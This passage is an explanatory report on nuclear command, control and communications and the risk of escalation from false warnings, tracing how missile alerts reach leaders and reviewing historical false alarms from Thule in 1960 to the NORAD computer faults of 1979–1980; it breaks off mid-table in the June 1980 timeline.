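# AI in nuclear command and control, and the risk that false sensor warnings cause escalation

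## How a missile warning reaches the person who can order a nuclear launch

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, computers, communication links, procedures and people through which a state detects an attack and directs its nuclear forces. American NC3 consists of perhaps 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), which also cites an estimate of $154 billion to sustain and modernise them between 2025 and 2034. US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces, intends to use artificial intelligence in NC3 to speed up human decisions. Much of the worry about such plans is that a leader could respond with real weapons to a false alarm, meaning a warning of attack when there is no attack.

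Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe the standard for American NC3 as "always/never". A launch order from the president must always get through, and a weapon must never go off by accident or without the president's authority. A false alarm can lead to disaster without breaking either half of that standard. Locks, codes and keys that several people must turn together will stop a rogue officer, but they won't stop a valid order that the president gives because of a false warning. Protection against that has to come earlier, before the warning reaches the president.

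### From the satellite to the command posts

The first sign of a launch is the heat of a large rocket's plume, which the US Space Force's infrared satellites detect almost at once. According to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), the satellites send their data to ground stations, which process it and immediately pass it to NORAD (the joint US-Canadian aerospace defence command in Colorado Springs), Strategic Command in Omaha and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon.

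To determine whether the heat came from a missile, the system compares it with the heat from earlier launches. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators on an investigation, explained that other phenomena in the atmosphere and on the Earth's surface give off infrared signatures similar to a missile's. Engineers could reduce false alarms by making the system less sensitive, but that would raise the risk of a missed detection, a real launch that the system fails to report. The senators called balancing these risks "a continuing problem".

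The second check comes from five large ground radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain, which have a range of about 3,000 miles and would detect an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) roughly ten minutes after launch, in the middle of its flight. They track the object, so computers can estimate where it came from and where it will land. Under a rule the military calls dual phenomenology, two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles must confirm an attack. Something that triggers a false alarm in a heat sensor is unlikely to also appear on radar as a solid object on the right trajectory. The rule guards only against sensor errors, so a fault in the computers further along the warning chain can still produce a false alarm. Neither kind of sensor can distinguish a nuclear warhead from a conventional one.

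Accounts differ on how strictly the United States applies dual phenomenology, the rule that at least two independent sensor systems must detect a threat. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, write that an alert goes out only after this has happened. But in 1980 satellite detections were enough to set off the first level of consultation. In Blair's (2019) reconstructed timeline in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, the warning teams report an initial level of confidence four minutes after launch, and the president may hear of the attack several minutes before any ground radar detects it. Dual phenomenology therefore seems to be more a condition for confirming an attack than a requirement for every warning sent to the White House.

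### The conferences

When the data look threatening, or just ambiguous, the command posts start a formal conference call. Hart and Goldwater described three levels of call by their 1980 names.

The lowest level of conference was the missile display conference, held among duty officers at the command posts. According to *Defensive Watch*, a 1985 account in Air & Space Forces Magazine, it began with NORAD's command director contacting the sensor sites while the Pentagon centre opened the line. The director then told everyone on the call whether the launch threatened North America. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference followed, which brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It could also set off early measures to help forces survive, such as getting aircraft ready to take off. The top level was the missile attack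 conference, which included the president.

Officers at the lower levels filtered out most warnings, according to the senators' counts. In 1979 there were 1,544 routine missile display conferences and another 78 about possible threats to North America. In the first half of 1980 there were 2,159 and 69. Over those eighteen months the threat assessment conference met four times, and a missile attack conference had never taken place. It is reassuring that these officers sorted out spurious signals every day, but the filtering also means that the first such call a president received would probably be one that required a real decision.

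In Knight-Boyle's account of the present system, which draws on interviews with General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, a warning moves up the ranks in the same way, but the stages have different names. Advisers join an emergency conference first, followed by increasingly senior officials and, if necessary, the president. Once the president wants to discuss nuclear strike options, the call becomes a nuclear decision conference, held to select, authenticate and transmit an order. Officers can skip steps. If the screens showed a massive surprise attack, the commander of Strategic Command or the officer in charge at the Pentagon centre would probably bring the president in immediately. Blair thought the first word might even come as a call to the president's mobile phone. Kehler and Greg Weaver, a former official on the Joint Staff, told Knight-Boyle that a formal notification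 procedure exists.

### The minutes available

An ICBM takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. A submarine can fire from much closer, and common estimates of the flight time for a missile launched near the coast are ten to fifteen minutes. Submarine-launched missiles could also destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts early in an attack, which would shorten the time the warning system works at full strength.

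Blair, a former missile launch officer, set out how the half hour might go. His timeline is an unofficial reconstruction.

| Minutes after a Russian launch | What happens in Blair's reconstruction |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the heat of the rocket |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in an attack |
| 4–9 | At medium or high confidence, officers notify the president and dial in advisers |
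| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles, and warning teams confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–20 | The president gives an order and proves their identity; the Pentagon transmits the order |
| 20–22 | Launch crews authenticate the order |
| 22–27 | US land-based missiles leave their silos |
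| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode in the United States |
| 35–40 | US submarines begin to launch |
| 50–60 | US warheads strike Russia |

On this schedule the president has about seven minutes to decide after a one-minute briefing, and the radar confirmation arrives partway through that time. Knight-Boyle reports expert estimates of less than ten minutes. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, puts the time for weighing options at two to three minutes at best. A separate analysis from the same organisation gives 18 to 28 minutes, but it subtracts only the launch procedure (two minutes for a silo missile, twelve for a submarine) from a 30-minute flight, so the remaining time must also cover detection, assessment and briefing. The estimates differ partly because they count different things, and nobody outside government can check how long the assessment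 would take.

As the last rows of the table show, Blair estimates that American submarines would fire only after the first Russian warheads had landed. They could wait that long because an attacker cannot easily find them at sea. The deadline of about twenty minutes comes from the land-based missiles, which sit in fixed silos and may not survive an attack.

### One person's decision, and the option to wait

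Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. A National Security Council paper set out this policy of sole authority in 1948, and the Defense Department reaffirmed it in 2024. The president has no legal duty to consult anyone. In Blair's account, the senior advisers on the call, including the Secretary of Defense, listen passively unless the president asks for their views.

A military aide carrying a briefcase called the "football" stays near the president at all times. The briefcase holds a book of prepared strike options and the means to contact a command centre. The president proves their identity with codes on a small card, and the Pentagon command centre then turns the decision into an encrypted message of about 150 characters. Five crews control each squadron of 50 silo missiles. Two crews are enough to launch them even if the other three refuse, and nobody can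 recall a missile in flight.

Service members must refuse an illegal order, and Kehler told Knight-Boyle that a president who called unexpectedly to ask for a strike would face questions. These checks offer some protection against an erratic president but little against a false alarm, because an order to retaliate during an apparent attack would look lawful to the people who received it, and they would have no time to question it.

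American policy allows the president either to launch on warning or to ride out an attack. Launch on warning, which US officials often call "launch under attack," means firing on sensor evidence alone, before any attacking warhead has exploded. Ride-out means absorbing the attack before deciding whether to retaliate. Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that US forces can withstand an initial attack and that a president need not rely on launching under attack.

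The quick option has been disputed for almost as long as it has existed. In a 1968 history published by the National Security Archive (2019), Strategic Air Command, the predecessor of Strategic Command, favoured "fire on warning" as the military answer to Soviet submarine missiles. A critique from inside the Carter administration accepted that a president could decide within a few minutes but objected that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

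Critics of prompt launch argue that a president who could not launch so fast would have to wait for better information (Congressional Research Service, 2024). Defenders reply that prompt launch is only an option and that the president can already delay. They are right about the president's formal powers, but whether a president could delay in practice depends on what the briefer says in that one minute, and on whether someone who has just heard that hundreds of missiles are about to be destroyed feels free to accept that loss. Knight-Boyle quotes William Perry, a former Secretary of Defense, and Tom Collina, who think the arrangement pushes a president towards launching.

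Ride-out means waiting for warheads to explode before retaliating. If the attack is real, the country would lose most of its silo missiles, and perhaps its command posts and president as well. But waiting makes retaliation for a false alarm very unlikely, because a false alarm produces no explosions.

### The Soviet and Russian procedure

The Soviet Union put more emphasis on waiting. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) reconstructs a procedure that let leaders react to a warning without yet ordering a launch. The public record behind this reconstruction is fragmentary and rests largely on memoirs and interviews.

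Russia's early-warning system grades an alarm by the size of the apparent attack, for instance "a single target" or "a massive launch". The alarm travels through the command centres of the early-warning army and the air defence forces to the General Staff, although the most serious alarms may go straight up the chain, with the evaluation following later. The duty officer at the General Staff then sets up a conference call on Kavkaz, a dedicated secure network. Podvig believes the call has to include the president (in Soviet times the General Secretary), the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agree, they use their Cheget terminals, the Russian "nuclear suitcases", to send what Podvig calls a preliminary command.

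In peacetime the system is physically incapable of carrying out a launch order. The preliminary command opens the channels through which such an order could pass, but it does not launch anything itself. Leaders could therefore issue it on fairly uncertain evidence. The General Staff would then wait for positive confirmation, normally nuclear detonations on Soviet territory. The leadership could order a launch only after that confirmation, and it might still decline, for example if a single explosion looked like an accident.

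Soviet planners had practical reasons for this. They had no radars far forward of their borders, so their warning came late, and satellites did not add much time. They also expected enough weapons to survive. In one Soviet document, planners assumed that only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began moving towards "launch from under attack", meaning retaliation while the strike was still in progress. Unlike the American "launch under attack", this still required waiting for the first detonations.

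An attack might kill the leaders while they waited. One way to address this risk was Perimeter, a backup communication system that used missiles to send launch commands directly to individual silos. The preliminary command also gave a reserve command post permission to order a launch if it detected nuclear explosions and had lost contact with both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post. According to Soviet documents, the system never ordered launches automatically once those conditions were met, as popular accounts of a "Dead Hand" claim it would. Planners in the 1980s did discuss such a mode, to be switched on in a period of threat after notifying the adversary, but the leadership gave the idea too little support. Someone in the chain still had to judge the situation, though how much freedom the officers at the reserve post had is unknown.

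Recent Russian doctrine leaves more room for launch on warning. CNA's English version of the 2020 text, *Foundations of State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2020), lists "reliable information about the launch of ballistic missiles" attacking Russia or its allies as one of the conditions for possible nuclear use. That condition was new to formal policy, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Releases Nuclear Deterrence Policy*. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) keeps it and adds another, reliable data on a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or other aerial vehicles. Podvig quotes the addition as a sign that Russia might launch on warning data alone, but the full clause also requires the attacking craft to cross the Russian border. Both texts leave the decision to the president.

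Podvig suspects that Russia still operates much as the Soviet Union did, since the factors that led the Soviet Union to wait have not changed. He also suspects that the doctrine may partly serve to keep an attacker uncertain. This reading is plausible, but he infers it from old procedures. If he is wrong, a false alarm in Moscow would be considerably more dangerous.

### The other nuclear states

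Much less is public about the other seven nuclear-armed states. Saltini and colleagues describe China's system as simpler, with little Cold War hardware to replace. China officially holds to a policy of no first use, and the Central Military Commission, under Xi Jinping, commands its forces. In India, a Political Council chaired by the prime minister holds authority. In Pakistan, it belongs to a National Command Authority, also under the prime minister, whose Strategic Plans Division runs nuclear affairs. Both countries keep their command hubs close to the political centre, and Saltini and colleagues worry about single points of failure. The British prime minister and the French president authorise the use of their own countries' weapons. Both states rely mainly on submarines at sea, which weakens any case for firing on a warning. A 2022 North Korean law gives command to Kim Jong Un and provides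 for an automatic strike if an attack endangers the command system, but outsiders do not know what machinery, if any, exists to carry it out. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, and its procedure is not public.

### Kinds of automation

Computers already do much of the work between sensor and leader, but "automation" can refer to quite different kinds of software. Rule-based automation follows prewritten instructions, such as raising an alert when a heat signal passes a fixed threshold. Machine learning fits a program's behaviour to example data, so the program might learn to distinguish missile plumes from other heat sources without anyone writing rules for doing so. A large language model is a machine-learning system trained on text that answers questions and writes reports. It could, for instance, summarise intelligence for the officers on a conference call.

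Saltini and colleagues describe existing American systems that classify alerts by preset thresholds, track the readiness of nuclear forces and compose the launch message after a human decides to launch. The automatic mode that Soviet planners considered for Perimeter would have needed no more advanced technology than this, because it only had to check whether a list of conditions was met.

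## How radars and satellites have mistaken other things for missiles

Warning satellites measure infrared light and warning radars measure radio echoes. Software infers from a signal's brightness, position and movement whether it came from a missile. Sunlight, the moon and a research rocket have produced signals similar enough to a missile's to set off an alarm.

### What an infrared satellite measures

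A rocket's exhaust is mainly hot water vapour and carbon dioxide. Both gases radiate strongly near 2.7 micrometres, and carbon dioxide also radiates strongly at 4.3 micrometres. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains that these bands suit a warning satellite because the same gases in the atmosphere are cold, so they absorb sunlight at these wavelengths and emit little light of their own. Through the right filter, a satellite sees a bright rocket plume against a fairly dark Earth.

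The absorbing air also hides the missile at first. A satellite observing at 2.7 micrometres cannot detect the plume until the missile has climbed 10 to 15 kilometres, about a minute into its flight. A satellite observing at 4.3 micrometres cannot detect it until the missile reaches 30 to 40 kilometres. Engineers accept the delay because observing at these wavelengths reduces false alarms.

Reflected sunlight remains the main problem. Sunlight reflected off low cloud or the sea loses most of its strength because it crosses the dense lower air twice. High cloud sits above much of that air, so its reflections are far less weakened when they reach the satellite. Large fires could also cause errors, because they produce hot carbon dioxide and water vapour, as missile engines do. But a fire's light must pass through the whole atmosphere, which weakens it, and a fire, unlike a missile, does not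 climb at several kilometres a second.

Movement is therefore a useful second test. The American Defense Support Program satellites, first deployed around 1970, used a row of about 6,000 infrared detectors that swept across the visible side of the Earth every ten seconds. Each reading covered roughly one square kilometre. The satellite filtered out the slowly varying background and sent any reading above a preset threshold to the ground. Comparing each reading with those taken ten seconds before and after removed most of the false ones, because a missile would have moved to a different square while a bright cloud would have stayed in the same one.

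Soviet designers relied more on viewing angle. Their Oko ("eye") satellites followed long elliptical orbits that took them about 32,000 kilometres above northern Europe, where they viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle, along the edge of the Earth. A rising missile would appear against black space, and the long path through the air would weaken sunlight reflected from the ground.

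### What a radar measures

A radar sends out pulses of radio waves and picks up their reflections. The delay gives an object's distance, the direction of the beam gives its position in the sky, and a shift in frequency (the Doppler effect) gives its speed towards or away from the radar. A missile follows a predictable curve once its engines stop, so a computer can estimate its path from a few such measurements.

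Many things besides missiles reflect radio waves. *Radars for the Detection and Tracking of Ballistic Missiles, Satellites, and Planets* (Stone and Banner, 2000) describes how engineers studied echoes from meteors and the aurora to learn how they would affect the false-alarm rate of American warning radars. Satellites and fragments of old rockets move fast enough to resemble missiles. The sun emits its own radio waves, which add noise to a receiver pointed towards it. That noise can hide real echoes or look like deliberate jamming, but it is less likely to form a track that resembles an incoming warhead.

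Dual phenomenology, the rule that two different kinds of sensor must confirm an attack, protects well against false warnings from sunlit cloud, which gives no radar echo, and from the moon, which has no exhaust plume. A harmless research rocket is harder to rule out because it has a hot plume and also gives a solid radar echo. Both kinds of sensor could report it correctly, and the warning of an attack would still be false.

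### The moon over Thule, 5 October 1960

The first American missile-warning radar station, at Thule in Greenland, had been operating for less than a week when the moon triggered its highest level of alarm. The station had four fixed antennas, each 400 feet wide. According to Ray's official Air Force history, *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, each antenna sent out two flat fans of radio energy, one 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other at 7 degrees. A missile coming over the Arctic would cross the lower fan and then the upper one, giving the computer enough to estimate its path.

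The original plan also included tracking radars that would follow a suspicious object and help reduce false alarms. A spending limit delayed them, and Thule did not get its first one until July 1961. The Air Force had asked in 1957 for a system that could reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric effects. But according to *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015), nobody had considered the moon during the design.

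When the moon rose into the lower fan, the radar was powerful enough to pick up its echo from 384,400 kilometres away. The echo took about two and a half seconds to return, and by then the radar had sent out many more pulses. A late echo of an old pulse could therefore be mistaken for a prompt echo of a newer pulse off a much closer object. The alarm at NORAD reached level five, then the highest level. According to Wright, the system reported a 99.9 percent certainty of an attack.

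However, the computer did not predict any points of impact, which Ray says is why NORAD treated the alarm as false. The object also took 20 minutes to get from the lower fan to the upper one, much longer than a missile would have taken. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues also report that the computer predicted no impact points in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a declassified study for the Defense Department, and add that Strategic Air Command treated the alarm as false too.

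Stone and Banner give a more dramatic account, in which the command centre had to validate the alert by telephone with the radar site before it could go to the president or the bombers. An Air Force captain at Thule thought the radar was malfunctioning and asked for time. He switched off the transmitter in the sector producing the alarms, and the echoes stopped. That test showed only that the signals were reflections of the radar's own pulses, but he correctly concluded that they came from the moon. Stone and Banner date this to 6 September, before the station had officially begun operating, so the October date in the two official histories is more likely.

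Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes "a frantic flap" across the continent, with bombers ready on their runways. In *BMEWS*, a memoir of working as a technician at Thule, McManus (1996) writes that the echoes flooded the computer and triggered thousands of warnings to NORAD, although the echoes' speeds and angles did not fit a missile. He also writes that the doors of Cheyenne Mountain, NORAD's underground headquarters, stayed locked for hours. That detail must be wrong, because in 1960 NORAD's operations centre was still in a three-storey building at Ent Air Force Base.

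The less alarming account has better support. The official historians may have wanted to play down an embarrassment, but they were writing secret documents for internal use, and the two histories agree on the main points.

The contractor, RCA, proposed a test that removed most of the moon alarms. A team from Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre at MIT, then suggested changing the radar's frequency about every two seconds. By the time an echo came back from the moon, the receiver would have moved to another frequency and would ignore it. This worked, but other false alarms followed. Some came from electrical interference caused by passing vehicles and maintenance equipment. Satellites and their fragments also set off alarms because they crossed both fans, as a missile would. Engineers installed a filter for them in July 1961. In each case the engineers learned of the problem from the alarms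 it caused. Wright expected China to find similar surprises if it built its own warning system.

On 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon mistook an incoming space object for a submarine-launched missile, according to the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*. William Odom, a White House military aide, joined the resulting threat assessment conference at four in the morning. He wrote in a memo that day, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), that the radar had reported with high confidence that the missile would land 150 nautical miles off the coast. The officers considered a higher-level call that would have brought in the Secretary of Defense, but decided against it because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

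### The Oko alarm, 26 September 1983

The Oko satellites formally entered service in December 1982, although Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) reports that the system was not fully ready. Soviet ground radars could give leaders perhaps 15 minutes of warning, and the satellites were supposed to extend this to about 30. On the night of the alarm, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the satellites' command centre south of Moscow. He mostly worked on the system's software, as deputy head of its department of combat algorithms.

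The satellite Cosmos 1382 was approaching the top of its orbit when the alarm sounded. Forden and colleagues calculated that Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American missile field, was then on a straight line between the satellite and the sun. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in all directions, but with this alignment near the equinox, high clouds over Montana could have acted like mirrors and reflected far more light into the sensor. The designers had chosen to have the satellite view the missile field at a grazing angle to keep sunlight out, but that angle would then have made the problem worse.

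Forden and colleagues call this explanation a guess, but it is a good one because it matches Podvig's account of the official investigation, which found that the software had misprocessed the signal in difficult lighting. The Soviet Union also seems to have started using a satellite over the eastern Atlantic as a backup the following year. With two very different viewing angles, at least one satellite would always be free of such reflections.

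The computer first reported one launch. A few minutes later it reported several, which raised the message to "missile attack", and the count eventually reached five. The computer automatically sent the alarm to the command centre of the early-warning army, and the alarm appears to have then reached the General Staff. Petrov therefore could not have kept it from his superiors, but he could tell them whether he believed it.

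Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong. Operators could also look at the satellite's picture without relying on the computer's assessment, and the picture did not confirm a launch. Petrov reported to the army command centre that the alarm was false.

He later gave several reasons. Relations with the United States were very tense that autumn, but he thought a surprise attack was unlikely. He also expected any American attack to involve far more than five missiles. The system was new, and he knew it produced false alarms. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that the ground radars showed nothing unusual. But missiles from Montana would have taken some minutes to come within their range, so the radars could not have settled the matter at the start.

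Petrov doubted the warning partly because it showed too few missiles for an American first strike. He could not have used that argument if the clouds had produced a hundred apparent launches, and it assumed something about American strategy that he could not check from his post. The lack of visual confirmation was a stronger reason for doubt because it came from the satellite's own data and did not require him to guess what the United States might do.

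The military set up a high-level commission, which reported to the defence minister. Petrov believed the investigators tried to make him a scapegoat so that nobody would have to admit to rushing a flawed system into service. The minister also had a "stern conversation" with the system's chief designer, according to Podvig's 2022 essay for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project.

### The Norwegian rocket, 25 January 1995

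Shortly before sunrise on 25 January 1995, NASA and Norwegian scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. The rocket, a four-stage Black Brant XII, was much larger than any that had flown from the site before. It climbed to about 1,500 kilometres while heading towards the North Pole, and came into view of a Russian early-warning radar near Olenegorsk, on the Kola peninsula.

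Forden and colleagues compared the rocket's flight with that of a Trident, the American submarine-launched missile, and found an unlucky series of similarities:

- The third stage had burned out before it rose above the radar's horizon. It trailed the rest of the rocket at about the speed and distance of a Trident's discarded first stage.
- The fourth stage matched the speed and height of a Trident flying on its second stage.
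- The rocket threw off its nosecone at about the same height and speed as a Trident would.

The radar's resolution was too low to tell the two apart. Forden and colleagues are nearly certain that the radar's computers were programmed to raise an alarm at this pattern.

The single rocket was flying away from Russia, but it could still have seemed threatening because its path crossed the route that American land-based missiles would take to Moscow. Nuclear explosions high on that route could have blinded the Russian radar just before a larger attack. Even with the radar working, a submarine attack from the Atlantic could have destroyed Moscow less than ten minutes after the radar first detected the missiles.

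How the Russians responded to the alarm is less certain. At the time, Russia had a full set of satellites watching the American missile fields, which would have shown that no land-based missiles had taken off. A blinding strike with no attack to follow would have made little sense. Forden and colleagues think this must have persuaded Russian leaders that the rocket was probably not the start of a coordinated attack, though this is an inference from what the satellites could detect. Russia had no such view of submarines in the Pacific, which may be why its leaders reportedly tracked the rocket for about ten minutes, until it was near its highest point, before ending the alert.

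Norway had announced the launch in advance. Podvig thinks the notice most likely never reached the radar's operators, and perhaps not the early-warning command centre either. Norway later changed its notification procedure.

Russia's satellites mattered in 1995 because they could show that no missile attack was under way. American satellites did the same in November 1979, when a training tape caused American screens to show a false Soviet attack. By 2000 Russia had largely lost the ability to make this check. Most of its satellites had failed or were drifting, and the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that the system could work for at most 17 hours a day. During the remaining hours, Russia could not use the satellites to help dismiss a false alarm from another sensor.

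### Two Soviet radar alarms

Podvig also describes two less familiar alarms at Soviet radars. On 13 January 1978 a senior Communist Party official visited a radar site in the Far East. As a demonstration, the commander ran the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm went to every higher command centre, including that of the General Staff. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed missiles were due to land. In March 1979 operators were using the path of an American missile for calibration, and a computer processed it as if it were real.

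In both cases the false signal came from data inside the system, not from anything the radar had detected. Podvig cites only one source for both, Mikhail Pervov's 2003 history of Russian missile defence, so the details are less certain than those of 1983 or 1995. If the account of 1978 is right, a false attack warning reached the top of the Soviet military and lasted for some minutes, and no one started the procedure for retaliation during that time.

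### How close 1983 and 1995 came to nuclear war

The usual account of the 1983 false alarm credits one man, Petrov, with preventing a nuclear war. *The Man Who Saved the World*, a short version from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, says he resisted both protocol and pressure to act quickly, and concludes that his decision may have saved the world from all-out war.

Podvig does not dispute Petrov's testimony and thinks he deserves praise, but he rejects the usual conclusion, which assumes that the Soviet Union would have launched its missiles on a warning alone. Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. At least three higher command centres stood between Petrov and any decision. Even if all of them had believed the alarm, the General Staff and the political leadership could at most have issued the preliminary command, which does not launch anything.

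Other evidence also suggests that somebody would have caught the error. The ground radars worked on a different physical principle, so sunlight on a cloud in Montana could not have caused a false detection. Within minutes they should have been able to detect the five reported missiles, and they would have found none. General Staff officers also had practice in doubting alarms, because false ones reached them fairly regularly. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces an order to go on combat alert, and all but one recognised it as a mistake.

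The evidence is weaker on what the higher command centres would have done without Petrov's report. Podvig finds no sign that they were ready to accept the alarm as real, but almost no documents on Soviet nuclear incidents are available, so the lack of evidence proves little. The centres also received Petrov's judgment along with the alarm, so their apparent calm doesn't show how they would have reacted if he had said nothing or had confirmed the attack. Podvig concedes in his 2022 essay that nobody knows what would have happened then. Yet in the same essay he calls it "certain" that someone would have recognised the alarm as false, while in his 2025 paper he says only that this was likely, which fits the evidence better.

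Podvig's view has also changed somewhat since 2000, when he, Forden and Postol wrote an article in which they called the 1983 incident "all but disastrous" and admitted that the launch arrangements of the time were unclear. His present view draws heavily on Valery Yarynich's 2003 book about Soviet command and control. The change makes his later judgment more credible, since he seems to have reached it by learning more about the procedure.

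On the whole, Podvig has the better case. It is very unlikely that Petrov was the only safeguard against a launch. The episode was still dangerous, because a preliminary command would have removed a physical barrier to launching during one of the tensest periods of the Cold War and given the reserve command post its conditional permission to order a launch. Further errors would still have been needed for a nuclear launch.

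The dispute about the 1995 incident is mostly over whether Boris Yeltsin used his nuclear briefcase, the Cheget terminal. The day after the launch, Yeltsin said he had used it to talk to military leaders during the incident. Forden and colleagues accepted in 2000 that he had taken a direct part in assessing the alarm and deciding not to retaliate. Podvig now doubts that anyone activated the terminals on the day of the launch. He writes that no knowledgeable source without a stake in the matter has confirmed it. He also cites a 2014 message from Blair as some evidence that officials demonstrated the terminal to Yeltsin the day after the incident.

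Neither side has strong evidence. Yeltsin was in a position to know, but his story calls for caution because it made him look calmly in command of a working system. Podvig's case rests on what witnesses did not confirm and on a private message. Early news reports don't help much. On the day of the launch, the Russian news agency Interfax reported that missile defences had shot the rocket down, although Russia had no such defences in the region. Interfax withdrew the story about an hour later.

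The radar alarm itself is much better established, and information about the launch seems to have reached a command centre in Moscow. If Yeltsin did open the briefcase, the standard procedure would have let him and the military leadership issue at most the preliminary command, and no account of the incident suggests that they did. This is reassuring only if Russia still waits for explosions before it retaliates. Podvig writes that a move to launch on warning would definitely make false alarms like this more dangerous.

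## How computer faults and test data have produced false attacks

In the alarms at Thule, over Montana and off Norway, the sensors detected something real and the system misinterpreted it. Several other false alarms started in the computers and communication lines that carry warnings to the command posts, without any sensor having detected anything.

Until June 1980, NORAD kept no record of the false messages its own equipment generated, so it is unclear how often they occurred. Its spokesmen guessed there were two or three a year. The routine conferences that Hart and Goldwater counted can't be used to estimate the number, because all of them began with a real physical signal or a change in how a sensor was set up.

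### Test data on the live screens, 9 November 1979

In the autumn of 1979 NORAD was still testing its new warning computer system, 427M. On 9 November a simulated Soviet attack, meant for these tests, appeared on the live warning display. The computers processed it like any other warning and automatically sent it to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain.

Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded a detailed account of the incident that Defense Secretary Harold Brown had written for President Carter. The operators could not tell at first that the attack was false. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, and the National Security Archive puts the total on the screens at 1,400 missiles. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, explains that the data resembled an all-out strike on American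 command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. The warning also appeared at several command centres at once, because all of them were receiving the same data from NORAD. Their agreement made a local fault seem unlikely but did not confirm the attack.

Sensor data showed that the alarm was false. Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon centre received some satellite and radar data directly, not through NORAD's computers. Within a minute, officers there saw that the satellites were working normally and had reported no launches. The radars were tracking no missiles either. The Pentagon centre called a threat assessment conference, and according to Brown the participants judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The National Security Archive gives eight minutes.

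By then ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's emergency airborne command post, without him on board. Accounts conflict on whether nuclear forces also went on alert. Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, while a New York Times article reprinted in Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* mentions a "low level alert" at missile bases. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that no nuclear forces had raised their alert. Brown's version is more credible because, although he had a department to defend, he was writing a top-secret memo to a president who could easily have checked it.

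Many accounts blame a technician for loading the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because the test software moved into the live display in a way nobody could explain. After about three months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but there was no money for it.

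The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, learned of the alarm and complained to Carter in *Oral Message by L. I. Brezhnev to President Carter*, writing that such a signal should cause "extreme anxiety" in any head of state. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the complaint as the start of a propaganda campaign. The American reply called the complaint "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, disagreed. He wrote that such alerts were not rare, that the complacency about them disturbed him, and that Americans would also worry if they heard of a similar Soviet alert (State Department, 1979).

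### The message that should have read zero

The three false alarms of May and June 1980 came from a message that NORAD sent constantly to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. It had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A small computer called a multiplexer prepared the message. When one of its chips failed, the multiplexer began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random, so different command posts received different false numbers.

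NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and never showed the false missiles. NORAD also had no display of what it was sending to others. An officer who called to ask about an attack would learn that NORAD saw nothing, while NORAD's equipment kept sending false missile warnings to that officer's screen.

On 28 May, Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. At almost the same time, the Pentagon's alternate command centre in Maryland showed 9,000. The display was so brief that nobody took alert measures, but NORAD began a technical investigation.

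The alarm of 3 June lasted much longer. Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs it from declassified documents, including Budura's NORAD chronology, *3/6 June False Indications* (1980). The sources differ on some details, and the first false attack may have appeared a minute later than the table shows.

| Eastern time, 3 June 1980 | What happened in Podvig's reconstruction |
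|---|---|
| 02:21 | The Pentagon centre's display briefly shows missiles classed as no threat |
| 02:25 | Strategic Air Command's display shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 eighteen seconds later |
| 02:27 | Strategic Air Command orders bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 02:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected an attack |
| 02:29 | With the display now clear, crews shut down the engines but stay aboard |
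| 02:31 | Strategic Air Command's display shows 2,020 ICBMs |
| 02:37 | The Pentagon centre's display shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
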